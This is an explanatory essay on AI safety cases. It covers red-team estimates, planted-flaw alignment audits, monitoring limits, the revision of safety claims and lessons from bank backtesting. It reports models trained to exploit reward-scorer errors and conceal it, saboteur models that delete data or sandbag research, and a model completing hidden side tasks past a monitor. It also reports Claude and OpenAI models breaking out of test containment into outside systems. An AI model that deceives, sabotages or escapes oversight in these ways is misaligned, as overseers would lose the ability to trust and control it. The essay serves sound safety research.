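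The estimate depends on the quality of the red team, so the safety case sets out how to recruit and pay one. The developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for succeeding and drops those who do much worse than the others. They may not own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a release. They get at least the resources and information that a novice would have. They can also attempt the requests in any order, including easiest first, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's. Apart from routine patching, the developer does not train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, because the safeguards might then work better against these attackers than against anyone else.

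One premise of the case is that red-team members are on average more competent than individual novices. That is not enough by itself once the public has access to the model. Suppose each of 20 red-team members has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak (a method that works on almost any request) in a month, and each of a million users has one-thousandth of that chance. The red team has an 18% chance of finding one that month, but at least one user almost certainly will, and can post it online.

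Clymer and colleagues note that people with no harmful intent may find and share such methods. In their scheme, the red team therefore keeps working after release and searches social media and black markets for new methods, as a real attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with illustrative figures, risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards suddenly failed completely, because each attempt took a long time. A month's delay would be far too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests.

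Real red-team results are less reassuring when scaled up in this way. Experts attacked a prototype of Anthropic's filters for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the hours are treated as independent, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about one such jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar effort. A million people who each try for one minute put in nearly 17,000 hours. Even if their time is only a tenth as effective as an expert's, the bound allows one or two successes.

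Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of which come from expert judgement. The final number is not precise, but a developer can use the model to see which way the risk moves when a new attack appears, and by roughly how much.

### Checking the search with planted flaws

A developer can plant known flaws and count how many a team finds, since nobody can directly measure how good the team is at finding unknown ones. At the payments company, a colleague planted 100 faults and the reviewers caught 97. With 95% confidence, the reviewers catch at least 92% of faults of the kind a colleague would plant.

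AI developers usually have far fewer examples. If a team finds each flaw with probability *d*, it finds all *n* of them with probability *d*ⁿ. The lowest detection rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

*d*ⁿ = 0.05

For *n* = 10, *d* is 0.74, so a team that finds ten flaws out of ten has shown only that its detection rate is at least about 74%. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to show 95%, and 299 out of 299 to show 99%.

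Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw. If a search with a 74% detection rate finds nothing, that chance falls to 2.8%. With a 99% detection rate, it falls to 0.1%. Both figures hold only for flaws like those planted to measure the detection rate.

In a 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues proposed a demanding version of the check. An evaluator trains one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to behave well throughout. The developer must then tell the two models apart using only inputs on which they behave identically. Clymer and colleagues rated evidence from such tests as moderate at best, because it depends on the planted flaw being analogous to a real one.

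### What the auditing exercises found

Anthropic has run several of these exercises on models, using alignment audits (investigations for hidden or unintended behaviour). *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the first. Researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the automatic scoring of AI answers had 52 errors, all invented for the exercise, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the scorer. They also trained it never to admit this.

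Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden aim, one of them after a single researcher worked for 90 minutes. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. A small part of that data explained the whole flaw, and developers cannot count on that being true of a real flaw. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

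A later Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, automated part of the work. One AI agent held hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic considered one of the three it missed relevant to sabotage. In that case, the model quietly underperformed at research, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of ability.

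In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

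Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and even statements of intent, but omitted this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The harmless versions were also unusually badly behaved, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Compared with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, all three would have stood out on scores alone.

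Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies on these three exercises and a fourth, in which auditors examined four Claude Sonnet 4 models that researchers had made subtly misaligned using realistic training. The automated audit rated all four worse than their comparison models, but a brief manual review found some worrying behaviour in the comparison models too. The table gives the detection rates that the results support.

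| Planted flaws | Found | Lowest plausible detection rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten behaviours, automated auditor | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| Four subtly misaligned models | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Three overt saboteurs, researcher with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 37% |

These limits assume that each flaw is an independent trial, but models made by similar methods are not fully independent, so the true limits are probably lower. Anthropic concluded that, in the weaker models it used, its methods catch at least the large majority of the behaviours studied. It had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which it considers the most likely to evade detection.

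### Whether the planted flaws were too easy

METR raised this objection in October 2025, when only the first two exercises existed. It found it unsurprising that auditors, especially with access to the training data, could catch behaviours so broad, common and easily triggered. It doubted whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated misalignment, and thought the exercises provided little evidence about that. It rated the issue as minor and still agreed that the overall risk was low.

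Anthropic published METR's review alongside its own report, and Anthropic's later work addresses part of the objection. The three saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues studied misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's own work. On ordinary customers' coding tasks, two of them committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time, and the auditor still caught them. But nobody had trained the models to hide, and all three sometimes sabotaged openly. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model whose sabotage always looked like honest error would be much harder to detect.

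*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on harder flaws. The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could talk to each model and then submit up to ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone and just over 50% with the best tools.

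The failures fit METR's objection well. The investigator easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but often missed those that depended on context. For example, one model gave gushing feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. The investigator usually found nothing odd until it had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then produced messages from supposed Anthropic researchers, which revealed the trigger.

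Detection also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Models that learned a behaviour from invented documents were much easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training comes from neither source, so a detection rate for planted flaws may not apply to it. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different investigator from Anthropic's internal one, and no human took part, so their figures do not measure Anthropic's real audits. They do show that a high detection rate for conspicuous flaws is weak evidence that an audit will find inconspicuous ones.

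A search can also miss failures, however well it recognises them, if it doesn't examine the material that contains them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

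### Trying to build a misaligned model on purpose

Anthropic also argues that a small accident in training is unlikely to produce a misaligned model, because its researchers have found it hard to produce one deliberately. In the February report, Anthropic says that small changes to its normal training do not readily produce models with coherent or subtle harmful goals, and gives three examples. A model that had learned to misbehave more widely after reward hacking did so inconsistently, with no single aim. Models trained to lie about certain subjects admitted it when pressed. The model in the first auditing exercise acquired its hidden aim only through heavy-handed training, and needed intensive further training to stop it confessing.

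This argument is useful because it helps estimate how likely a flaw was before anyone searched for it. If that probability was 1% rather than 10%, and a search with a 74% detection rate finds nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is about 0.3% rather than 2.8%.

Evidence from deliberate attempts to make a model fail is weaker for large training runs than for small accidents. Researchers tried a limited number of methods, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including strategies nobody thought of. Models may also learn concealment easily once training rewards it. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models against confessing, the confession rate of those that had learned from documents fell from about 51% of prompts to about 2%.

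Much therefore depends on whether ordinary training accidentally rewards concealment. METR thought this was possible for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had penalised the reward hacking it caught, which could have taught the model to hide reward hacking instead of avoiding it. METR also reports that Anthropic first described the training pressure on the model's written reasoning as negligible, but later found evidence that it might not have been.

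Failed attempts are also hard to count, because if a small change did produce a model that hid its goals well, researchers might record it as a model that had stayed aligned. The scarcity of convincing examples also limits the planted-flaw exercises, since researchers can't test whether an audit would catch a kind of model they don't know how to make. Anthropic concedes that most of these attempts used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, which are less capable and less coherent than Opus 4.6, and claims only that the difficulty of the attempts is "some evidence".

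## Limiting the claim to stated conditions and revising it

A developer can also claim safety only for conditions close to those it has evidence about, watch for departures from them, and redo the argument when one occurs. For example, the payments company could limit its claim to small changes outside the payment code, and only until the end of June. A limited claim is easier to defend because track records, training and stress tests all support predictions best when the new conditions are close to the old ones.

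A developer that limits its safety claim to stated conditions has to notice when those conditions lapse and act in time. Suppose it estimates a 0.1% chance that its assistant will cause serious harm by the end of June if the conditions hold. It also estimates a 20% chance that they will lapse, perhaps because a team starts using the assistant on payment code. Half of such lapses would go unnoticed, and an unnoticed lapse would have a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Lapses then add 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.5%, which is five times the risk inside the stated conditions. Better checks on how people use the assistant would therefore lower the total risk, while more testing of the assistant would barely change it.

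### The conditions in Anthropic's pilot report

In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed thirteen claims that its argument depended on. For each, it gave examples of what would cast doubt on the claim unless further investigation resolved it. The table shows seven of the claims.

| The argument assumes that | What would cast doubt on this |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | Wide use of a newly fine-tuned model, unless the extra training took less than 5% of the earlier fine-tuning computation and should not affect alignment |
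| Tests can detect a model's skill at deception | A new method that more than halves Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test |
| No new ability undermines the audit | An improvement in reasoning equal to three months of progress by leading models in early 2025 |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff with meaningful sight of its behaviour, in a setting where it could do serious damage |
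| People take part in critical safety and security research | The model doing nearly all the work in one such area, with no expert routinely checking it in depth |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports of any language model in such a role in a government that uses Claude |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as many reinforcement-learning attempts as the last covered model, or pretraining gains equal to a fivefold increase in computation |

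How much of the work must be redone depends on the size of the change. After ordinary fine-tuning, Anthropic thought it could repeat only part of the audit. It expected to revise and re-approve the whole report if reasoning improved by much more than three months' worth of progress, or if a competitive new model did far more of its thinking outside readable text.

The reasoning limit allows a fixed amount of progress, even if the field speeds up. If models began to improve twice as fast, they would reach the limit in six weeks instead of three months.

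The figure of 25 staff is harder to interpret. If each person independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting a problem, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 93% with 25 people and 65% with ten. But if everyone assumes that someone else will report it, and each person's chance falls to 2%, the chance with 25 people is only 40%.

The 5% exemption for fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Anthropic expected nearly all new models to need a fresh audit because even a little fine-tuning can change alignment significantly, as it did when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical advice. Because the amount of computation is a poor guide to the effect on alignment, the exemption depends mostly on its other condition, the developer's own forecast that the extra training will leave alignment unchanged.

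The trigger for sabotage skills, a new method that halves Opus 4's failure rates, looks too loose. In the test of completing a harmful side task unnoticed, Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, and succeeded 26% of the time when it could reason where the monitor couldn't see. To set off the trigger, a method would have to raise success above 50% in the first version of the test and above 63% in the second. A method that raised it to 40% would be alarming but would not set off the trigger.

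### Which later models the argument covered

Anthropic worked through the whole list for Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update to Opus 4, and concluded that the argument covered the new model. Before the release, it ran a shorter audit that included an automated auditor, tests for behaviour such as blackmail, and the side-task test, and found no major new cause for concern. Opus 4.1 was moderately better than Opus 4 at working as an agent but no better at the side-task test, and it did not reason significantly differently.

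For six of the thirteen claims, including the one about governments, Anthropic wrote only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the claims still hold. For example, a government could come to rely heavily on Claude without a new release.

Anthropic decided that the argument did not straightforwardly cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models showed more evaluation awareness (the ability to recognise a test), which the report did not address well. The report would have needed at least minor revisions to cover these models.

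Anthropic had already released both models when it finished the report in October 2025. Readers could see from the conditions which models the argument covered, but the conditions did not delay a release. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for Opus 4, so the timing did not breach it. Still, a developer that treats its conditions as binding would have to finish the new argument before releasing the new model.

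### Limits that a car can detect

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe under particular environmental conditions, called its operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, the domain might be certain streets in one city, below 40 miles an hour, without snow. The car can check most of these limits with a map, a speedometer and cameras. If it starts to snow, the car can pull over.

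Limits on a general-purpose model are much harder to check. Suppose the payments company lets its assistant change anything except the payment code, and the assistant edits a shared routine that calculates dates. The payment software uses that routine to decide when to charge customers, so the assistant has changed how payments work without touching a forbidden file. A filter on file names would not block this edit, so the company would need someone who understands which other code the payment software depends on.

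Long describes a related decision about where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. Drawing it too tightly leaves some risks unaddressed, while drawing it too widely forces the safety case to deal with risks the designer cannot control. Customers who build on an AI model raise this problem. Anthropic says that they can connect Claude to whatever powerful tools they like and will not always tell the company or the model what effects those tools can have. Long also points out that engineers usually consider harm from intended use, not from deliberate abuse. A model open to the public will face both kinds of use.

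Even the simplest condition, that people are using the version the developer assessed, is difficult for outsiders to confirm. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) contrasts AI models with operating systems whose makers publish reproducible builds. Anyone can compute a short fingerprint of each operating system component and compare it with the published one. Users of an AI model have no equivalent way to check that it is the model the auditors examined.

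### Keeping the argument up to date

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before deployment and seldom update it afterwards, partly because updating one by hand is expensive. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes automating some of this work with methods from driverless cars. The developer links each claim to measurements, called safety performance indicators, and to the current state of the system. When a measurement crosses its limit, software flags every part of the argument that depends on it, and people decide what to do. The paper demonstrates this on a template for arguing about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

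The payments company's argument depends on reviewers catching 97% of faults. A colleague could check this by planting 20 faults a month and flagging the claim whenever reviewers miss too many. The table compares two possible limits on the number missed.

| Flag the claim if reviewers miss at least | Monthly chance of a false alarm (true rate still 97%) | Monthly chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
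|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 faults | 12% | 93% |
| 3 of 20 faults | 2% | 79% |

With the stricter limit, the company would get a false alarm about every eight months. That is a minor burden if a flag means an hour's investigation, but a major one if it means taking the assistant away from 200 engineers. When false alarms are very disruptive, people tend to raise the limit or stop responding. The measurement also covers only the kinds of mistake that the colleague plants, so it would not show that the assistant had started to make a different kind.

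Developers can also change the conditions gradually. In staged release, as Fortune (2025) describes it, a developer gives a model to a small group, such as internal testers, and examines the results before giving it to more people. Anthropic usually took several days or weeks to make a new model the default for its own staff. It found that staff used a new model more cautiously in the first few days and were especially inclined to report problems. Their reports make the early stage informative, but because they are still checking the model's work, harm that happens only after people stop checking will not show up.

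METR's *Frontier Risk Report* limits its conclusion to a single window of time, which makes clear that it is not a judgement about later models. But someone deciding about a new model today needs a new assessment, which takes time to write.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Sometimes a condition fails while the developer believes it holds. In 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards, behind controls intended to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. An argument that the tests were safe because the models could not get out would have failed at that point.

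OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, gave this incident as one of two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The other was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links capabilities to required protections. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

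OpenAI had said in advance what finding would call for more protection, looked for it, and responded before release, which is roughly how a limited claim should work. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. A company that sets its own conditions can loosen them as well as tighten them. Enforcing good conditions also takes considerable computing power. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

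Later in September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process should work:

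1. The training team writes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
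4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The last step makes the safety case a condition for continuing, which Anthropic's pilot report was not. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

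In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The offline condition is close to a car's operational design domain, because software can check it and stopping a training run is about as safe as pulling over. An equally safe way to stop is much harder to find for a model that is halfway through reorganising a hospital's records.

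In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to relying on safety cases to decide when companies should stop. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover would rather restrict AI research now, for instance by barring companies from using models less than six months old for that research. This rule is easier to check because it depends on a date. It would also apply to safe models, and Westover acknowledges that delay has downsides.

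### The objection that safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers and a lawyer at the University of York, accept that developers should keep revising safety cases after release, but object that they usually start writing them only at release. In their view, AI researchers tend to call a model safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it kept running when they fired birds into it in tests.

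In the approach they recommend, the developer starts by listing hazards (potential sources of harm) before building anything. It tries to remove each one, reduces those it cannot remove, and records what risk remains and who accepted it. If a model might help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer checks what dangerous material is in the pretraining data long before testing whether the finished model refuses to discuss it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and other York researchers, takes the same whole-system view. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".

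Feakins and colleagues explain that British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Anthropic's table shows when an argument stops applying but not whether a safer design was available, so a developer could satisfy every condition in it and still fail this test.

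The objection is good, but it applies less to recent work than to the early proposals. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety case starts during training. Anthropic's pilot report lists changes that would reduce risk in later models, such as more training designed to improve alignment. Both still start after many of the choices that interest Feakins and colleagues, such as what data to train on and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

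Developers would still need to revise the argument later even if they analysed hazards earlier. An engine designer can list most of the ways an engine fails, but Feakins and colleagues concede that it is unclear which hazards AI developers should list, and that many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere will be hard to apply to systems this unpredictable.

### When noticing is too late

Monitoring protects people only if someone notices a problem in time to prevent or undo most of the harm. At the time of the pilot report, Anthropic's AI supervisor checked a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands for most staff, and in one early trial a monitor caught half of a set of simulated attacks. A monitor that checks one harmful action in ten and flags half of those catches one in 20, so the first alarm would come, on average, at the 20th harmful action. Anthropic's actual coverage was better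 than this because its supervisor also read the earlier steps in each session.

Engineers can find and fix the 20 actions if they are bugs, but nobody can undo a leak of confidential data. Anthropic considered leaks the least well-controlled of the dangers it examined with Opus 4, and said more generally that its evidence gave less reassurance about harm from one-off actions. It thought that monitoring most internal use and letting the monitor stop the model in rare cases could cut risk more than tenfold.

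Even a fast stop may come too late. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞, but someone has to give the instruction. If people take ten minutes to notice a problem and decide what to do, the 35 seconds add little to the delay. A command that deletes a database may finish in less than a second.

Undoing harm can also mean tracing where a model's output was used. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that, under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should be able to identify everything that used a misaligned model's output, such as training data it wrote or scores it gave to other models. Without such records, a company could withdraw the faulty model but keep using others that had learned from it.

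Limits on use stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Buhl and colleagues count both this and access through the developer's servers as deployment. A developer can watch how people use a model on its own servers, and can repair or withdraw it, but anyone with the weights can run the model privately, retrain it to remove its safeguards and keep it forever. A claim that such a model is safe until the end of June is useless, because people will still have it in July. The developer has to argue that the model would be acceptably safe whatever people did with it, including with software that nobody has written yet.

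Releasing a model's weights in stages lets a developer change only the releases it has not yet made. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes during 2019, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse between releases. If it had found serious harm, it could have withheld the largest version, but it could not have recalled the others. Developers also lose control of weights that are stolen. Westover argues that companies' security is not yet good enough to stop governments from stealing their work, and that blocking dangerous deployments would not prevent such theft.

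### What California requires when conditions change

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some kinds of revision compulsory, though it does not require safety cases. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, they must state what would trigger an update and how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

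Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months by default, large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI says it will update its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for this law and the EU's AI Act, as its processes and legal duties change.

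The effect of SB 53 depends heavily on how California applies it, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond its borders. The law ties new reports more closely to changes in the model than to changes in how people use it. If a company gave an unmodified model access to a million more people's email, SB 53 would not require a new deployment report for that reason alone.

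## What finance learned from backtests that failed

Banks have used past data to predict the future for much longer than AI developers have, and they find out much sooner whether they were right. Every evening a large bank estimates how much it could lose the next day, and a day later it can compare that estimate with what it actually lost. Regulators have used this comparison to judge banks' risk models since the 1990s. The results from the 2007–2008 crisis are good evidence on whether data from a calm period can predict losses in a turbulent one.

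### Value at Risk and its backtest

The bank's estimate is its Value at Risk (VaR), a loss it should rarely exceed over a set period. If its one-day VaR at 99% confidence is 100 million francs, its model predicts a larger loss on one trading day in 100. VaR does not indicate how much larger. Many banks calculate it by historical simulation. They take each day's market movements from the past few years, work out what their current positions would gain or lose from them, and find the loss that only 1% of those days would exceed.

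A backtest checks the predictions of a risk model or trading strategy against past data. For VaR, the bank counts "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than the estimate. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set the standard that bank supervisors still use. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, which has no consequences. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where it has to show its model is sound, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume the model is faulty.

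Too many exceptions cost a bank money by raising the capital it must hold. Capital is funding from the bank's owners, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Under the 1996 rules, a bank needed capital of at least three times its ten-day VaR, and the multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceptions and 4 at ten. The Basel Committee uses the same zones today, with multipliers from 1.5 to 2 applied to a harsher measure of risk. The penalty still matters to banks. After UBS took over Credit Suisse, three exceptions in one quarter on the inherited positions left it two exceptions short of a higher multiplier, according to *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions*.

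### What one year of data can show

Statisticians can also test the count formally. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, compared how well two failure rates explain the record: the rate *p* that the model predicts, and the rate *x*/*n* that the bank observed, with *x* exceptions in *n* days. The statistic is

LR = 2 ln [ (*x*/*n*)ˣ (1 − *x*/*n*)ⁿ⁻ˣ / *p*ˣ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ ]

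By convention, the test rejects the model if LR is above 3.84, which happens to an accurate model about 5% of the time in large samples. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 250, six exceptions give an LR of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the test rejects a model with seven or more. It also rejects a model with no exceptions (LR = 5.0), because such a model is probably overestimating losses.

The table shows how often each test would pass models of different quality, using the Basle Committee's probabilities. A model that covers 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, and one that covers 97% has three times as many.

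| Days the model really covers | Stays in the green zone | Passes Kupiec's test |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89% | 91% |
| 98% | 44% | 76% |
| 97% | 13% | 37% |

A model that is wrong by a factor of two therefore has close to an even chance of staying in the green zone for a year, and a three-in-four chance of passing Kupiec's test. With four years of data, it would still pass Kupiec's test about 22% of the time. The committee acknowledged that its own test had limited power to tell good models from bad ones, but adopted it because the alternative was pure judgement.

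These probabilities assume that days are independent and that the model's true coverage stays the same. The committee also warned in 1996 that markets could undergo a "major regime shift", in which volatilities and correlations all change at once and even a good model produces a run of exceptions. It thought supervisors might then excuse the bank, though only in extraordinary circumstances.

### UBS goes from no exceptions to fifty

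UBS reported 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The bank had gone at least 2,000 trading days without one, so the 3/*n* rule would have put the daily chance of an exception below 0.15%. In that third quarter, exceptions occurred on about 25% of trading days.

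UBS's long record without exceptions was a sign that something was wrong with its model. An accurate 99% model should have produced about 20 exceptions in 2,000 days, and the chance of none was about one in 500 million. The model must have overstated losses on ordinary days, and it then badly understated losses in a crisis. The Basel zones could not reveal this, because a year without exceptions counts as the best possible result.

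UBS's *Registration Document* (2009) records 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. The 2008 count might have been higher if UBS had not removed its illiquid American mortgage positions from the calculation at the start of that year. UBS said VaR was not an adequate measure of their risk. Its ten-day VaR fell from 665 million francs to 306 million, according to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, and losses still exceeded VaR on 11 days in the first quarter. UBS was right that VaR suited these positions badly, but removing them meant the backtest no longer covered the assets that had caused the largest losses.

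At other banks, too, the number of exceptions had little to do with the danger of failure. In the same quarter of 2007, Lehman Brothers reported three exceptions at the 95% level, almost exactly the number expected from an accurate model. It went bankrupt a year later. Bear Stearns reported ten at that level and collapsed sooner, but Goldman Sachs reported five and survived. A VaR backtest checks daily trading losses, whereas Lehman failed because other firms stopped lending to it and doubted what its assets were worth.

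### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, announced that one of the bank's main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. He explained that Goldman had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2011, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*). A standard deviation measures the typical size of a fluctuation. If daily returns follow a bell curve, a loss of 25 standard deviations should happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

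Bad luck can't plausibly explain these losses, so the model must have been wrong. Under a curve with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom), such a loss should happen about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be extremely unlikely if the days were independent, so that assumption was evidently wrong too.

Goldman had the same problem again in January 2015. Switzerland's central bank had promised since 2011 not to let the franc rise beyond a fixed rate against the euro, then abandoned the promise without warning. The economist John Kay noted that Viniar's successor called the result a "20-plus standard deviation" event. The rate had barely moved for more than three years because the central bank was holding it at the limit. Data from those years, though very informative about the franc under the promise, gave almost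 no basis for predicting how it would move without it.

### Why the calm records misled

Banks had estimated risk from too short a history. UBS's VaR model and stress tests relied on the previous five years, a period of fairly steady growth, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an account of the bank's April 2008 report to shareholders. Five years contains about 1,250 trading days, so the worst 1% is only 12 or 13 days. A historical simulation adjusts fully to a crisis only after it has produced about that many bad days.

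But this cannot have been the only problem. UBS had its 13th exception in the third quarter of 2007 and kept having them throughout 2008. Growing losses explain some of these exceptions. UBS also blamed a breakdown in the relationship between its positions and the hedges meant to offset them. UBS's *Q2 report* (2008) describes 11 exceptions in half a quarter, when assets that had previously moved together moved apart. Markets were recovering at the time, and the extra interest that risky borrowers paid was falling unusually fast.

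A hedge can fail without either asset becoming more volatile. Suppose a bank owns one asset and has bet against a similar one, and the value of each typically moves by 10 million francs a day. If their correlation is 0.95, the combined position typically moves by

10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 3.2 million francs

If the correlation falls to 0.5, the typical movement rises to 10 million. The bank's risk has tripled, but a VaR model that uses the old correlation will not show any of the increase.

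#### Top-rated mortgage securities

The same mistake about correlation made mortgage securities look safe. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans or securities and divides the income into layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if at least 16 default. If the defaults are independent, the top layer has about a one in 27,000 chance of losing money.

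Now suppose there is a 2% chance that house prices fall across the whole country, and that each loan then has a 30% chance of default. Otherwise each loan's chance of default is about 4.5%, which keeps the average at 5%. The top layer now loses money about one time in 50, over 500 times as often, even though no individual loan has become riskier. If the chance of a national fall is 2% each year, independent of other years, there is an 82% chance that ten years of data contain no such fall.

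UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on the top layers of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), out of total write-downs of $42.8 billion, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). These layers had the highest rating, AAA, but the rating agencies had not allowed for how quickly a falling market could wipe out the layers underneath. UBS treated the top layers like other AAA debt, so its value-at-risk (VaR) model assigned them almost no risk. They required little capital and dropped out of the main risk reports, and most business lines had no limit on the total they could hold.

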